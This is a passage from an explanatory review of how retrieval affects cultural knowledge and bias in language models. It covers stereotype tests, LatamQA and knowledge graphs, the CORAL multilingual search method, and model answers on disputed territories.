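The second test asked models to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype. A question might describe somebody as "a fighter" and offer four nationalities. The correct response is always that the model is unsure. Gemini picked the stereotyped nationality much more often with search than without it. The researchers suggest that web pages can make stereotypes look like facts. Models also tend to abstain less once they have retrieved text, which could explain part of the change.

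In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) found the opposite effect with Llama 3 8B, another older model. Retrieval lowered its overall score for social bias from 2.72 to about 2.3. But when they asked the model to reason step by step, retrieval raised the score from 2.77 to between 3.4 and 3.5. Many current models reason before they answer, so a builder should test for stereotypes with the reasoning settings users will get.

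Retrieval also made no significant difference to how culturally informed people found Gemini's stories. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had nine people from each of the ten countries judge stories written with search, with the team's collection and with neither. Some of the stories set in Mexico named more local dishes and games when the model had retrieved text. But with search, Gemini sometimes wrote a summary of facts instead of a story, and the judges rated those responses lower.

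### Why retrieval did so well on LatamQA

Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) report much larger gains on questions about Latin American culture in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*. They used LatamQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia articles about music, food, crafts and similar subjects. A small Qwen model answered 60.2% correctly without retrieval and 93.4% with it.

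The team also tried a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. Software extracted the triples from 5,848 Spanish articles. For each question, the system selected a connected part of the graph and gave it to the model both as text and in a compressed numerical form. Accuracy reached 89.7%, removing about three-quarters of the errors while using less than a third as much context as ordinary retrieval. Listing the most similar triples instead reached only 75.6%. Much of the graph's success therefore depended on the component that compressed it, which the researchers had trained on other LatamQA questions.

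Retrieval was easier on LatamQA because the questions came from the same articles that the system searched, so the answer was always in the collection. It was also easier because the search query included all four options, and therefore the words of the correct answer. With four options to choose from, a model could also answer correctly by ruling out the other three.

Lucky guesses explain little of the gain. If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, a score of 60.2% would mean it knew about 47% of the answers, and a score of 93.4% would mean it knew about 91%.

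Other multiple-choice tests suggest that coverage of the answers in the searched text matters more than format. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of the Hakka, a minority in Taiwan, with questions drawn from the reference material it searched. *CORAL* (Lee, Song and Kang, 2026) used the BLEnD questions but searched Wikipedia, and nobody had checked whether Wikipedia contained the answers. The table compares ordinary retrieval in these studies with LatamQA and MSQA.

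| Test | Format | Text searched | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatamQA | Multiple choice | Articles behind the questions | 60.2 | 93.4 |
| Hakka facts (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Multiple choice | Material behind the questions | 76.6 | 96.7 |
| BLEnD | Multiple choice | Wikipedia in 13 languages | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| MSQA | Short written answer | Open web | 21.1 | 25.9 |

The LatamQA and BLEnD results both come from models with about 3 billion parameters that had similar scores without retrieval. Retrieval added 33 points where the collection was sure to contain the answer and about 1 point where it was not. The questions and retrievers also differed, so coverage may not explain the whole gap. Still, a builder who reads that retrieval "solved" a cultural benchmark should check whether the questions came from the collection.

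The Hakka study also included questions about creative uses of the culture, such as planning an exhibition. Retrieval raised scores on these by only 1 to 3 points, from 83–85% to about 86%. These questions were also multiple choice, so the scores don't show how well the models would plan an exhibition themselves.

A collection based on Wikipedia can also make coverage look better than it is. Poulenard and colleagues had 1,306 articles about music but only 140 about crafts, and they point out that customs passed on by word of mouth are underrepresented. A model could score very well on LatamQA and still answer few questions correctly about how people in a particular village make pottery.

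### Changing where the system searches

CORAL tries to correct a poor search by changing the languages it searches as well as the query. It works in five steps:

1. A language model called the planner chooses up to three of 13 language editions of Wikipedia.
2. The retriever fetches five passages from each.
3. A second model, the critic, scores every passage and discards the weak ones.
4. The critic decides whether the remaining passages are enough to answer the question.
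5. If they are not, the planner chooses other languages, rewrites the query or does both, and the search runs again.

The critic scores four qualities from 0 to 5, including compatibility, which is how well the passage fits the language, culture and subject of the question.

total = relevance + 0.5 × (usefulness + clarity + compatibility)

The critic accepts a passage only if its total score is at least 6 and it scores at least 2 for each quality. Suppose a user asks about wedding gifts in Mexico and the search finds a page about wedding gifts in Spain. The page might score 5 for relevance, 4 each for usefulness and clarity, and 1 for compatibility. Its total would be 9.5, but the critic would reject it because its compatibility score is below 2.

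One of the paper's example questions is about *jesa*, a Korean rite in which people bow twice to honour their ancestors. A search across all 13 languages returned passages on Confucianism, first birthdays and the harvest festival Chuseok, along with some that mentioned *jesa* without describing the ritual. CORAL found a Korean passage that explained the steps, including the bows.

Lee, Song and Kang tested the method on BLEnD and on CLIcK, a set of Korean questions taken largely from official exams and teaching materials. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly with Qwen3-235B as planner and critic. It groups the BLEnD results by how much text and other data exist in the local language.

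| Search | BLEnD, few resources | BLEnD, medium | BLEnD, many | CLIcK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 63.1 | 69.3 | 48.1 |
| Local language only | 51.9 | 60.8 | 67.4 | 53.5 |
| Local language and English | 56.1 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 54.2 |
| All 13 languages | 56.6 | 65.9 | 69.8 | 50.8 |
| CORAL | 61.8 | 70.4 | 72.8 | 58.9 |

Searching only in the local language gave worse results on BLEnD than not searching. Small Wikipedias often lack the answer, and loosely related passages can lead the model to a wrong one. The BLEnD questions were also in English, so the retriever had to match across languages. On the Korean exam questions, searching Korean Wikipedia alone helped.

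CORAL beat every simpler method, including one that searched all the languages and translated the passages into English. That method reached 57.8% on low-resource languages, 4 points below CORAL. Choosing which languages to search accounted for most of CORAL's gain on CLIcK, raising the score from 50.8% to 57.4%. Rewriting the query added the remaining 1.5 points.

Part of the gain may come from the planner adding cultural information it learned in training to new queries. The planner has nearly eighty times as many parameters as the model that writes the answer. None of the six answering models tested was as large as the planner, so the results don't show whether the planner would have done better by answering the questions itself. With Qwen3-8B as the answering model, CORAL's advantage over no retrieval on BLEnD fell from 5.7 points to 2.5.

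The extra searches are few, at 1.3 rounds per question on BLEnD and 1.5 on CLIcK, but the planner and critic together used about 21,500 tokens per question on CLIcK. A small regional team might use the planner and critic only for questions that a classifier marks as cultural.

Choosing a language also doesn't determine the country. Spain and Mexico share one Wikipedia edition, as do Portugal and Brazil, so in many regional systems only the compatibility score would separate one country's passages from the other's. A builder could add the country or region to each passage's stored details and use it in the search. To test this, the builder could ask the same question for two places, such as Lisbon and São Paulo, and check that the sources and the answer change.

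### When countries claim the same territory

For disputed subjects, the choice of sources can determine the answer. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* using BordIRLines, a benchmark of 251 disputed territories and 49 languages. They asked models which country each territory belongs to, using the languages of the countries that claim it. The models received ten Wikipedia passages and had to choose one claimant.

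The researchers compared passages in the question's language with passages from several languages. A question in Arabic about Ceuta would come with Arabic passages in the first case and a selection from Arabic, Spanish and English in the second.

They measured how often a model gave the same answer in different languages, and whether it favoured the country whose language the user wrote in. The second measure compares answers in the language of the country that controls the territory with answers in the other claimants' languages:

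bias = (share naming the controlling country in its own language − share in the other languages) / share in the other languages

If a model names the controlling country 90% of the time in that country's language and 72% of the time in the others, the bias is (90 − 72)/72, or 25%.

The table shows the results for Command-R, the model that retrieval affected most.

| Passages | Same answer across languages | Bias |
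|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 28.7% |
| Question's language only | 74.3% | 12.2% |
| Several languages | 78.7% | 5.9% |

Passages in the question's language made some models' answers less consistent. GPT-4o mini's consistency fell from 78.6% to 71.7% and GPT-4o's from 79.9% to 77.2%. Passages in several languages reduced bias more than passages in one language. The bias reversed when the researchers used passages in a different language from the question, so the models were responding to the passages as well as to the question's language.

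Retrieval can also shift answers toward whichever view is more common in the collection. Without retrieved passages, GPT-4o mini tended to assign Crimea to Russia. When given passages that mostly supported Ukraine's position, it consistently chose Ukraine.

A model's answer can depend on the language of the question even when the evidence is the same. Six governments claim the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Given the same neutral English passage, GPT-4o chose Vietnam when the question was in Vietnamese and China when it was in Chinese, with plausible reasons both times.

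A consistent model isn't necessarily neutral. A model that always supported the same claimant would get a perfect score for consistency, and searching only English Wikipedia produced the most consistent answers. BordIRLines also makes the model choose between claimants, so it doesn't test the response most users need, which is an explanation of who controls the territory, who else claims it and on what grounds. A builder should test for that separately by asking the same question in each claimant's language.

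Wikipedia asks its editors to write neutrally, but many news sources take a government's side. In a follow-up, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models articles from state media, a term that covers independent public broadcasters as well as government-controlled outlets. Articles from one country's state media moved answers toward that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which are often aimed at foreign readers. Adding English sources to a search therefore doesn't guarantee an outside view.

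State media also make up more of the available text in some languages than in others. In one large web collection, they account for 5.3% of the Arabic pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, but 0.2% of the Chinese pages. Of the Arabic state media pages, 83% come from outlets that the study classes as government-controlled, including Al Jazeera. A search that takes one passage from each claimant's language could therefore return only the positions of governments and miss the views of people who live in the disputed territory.
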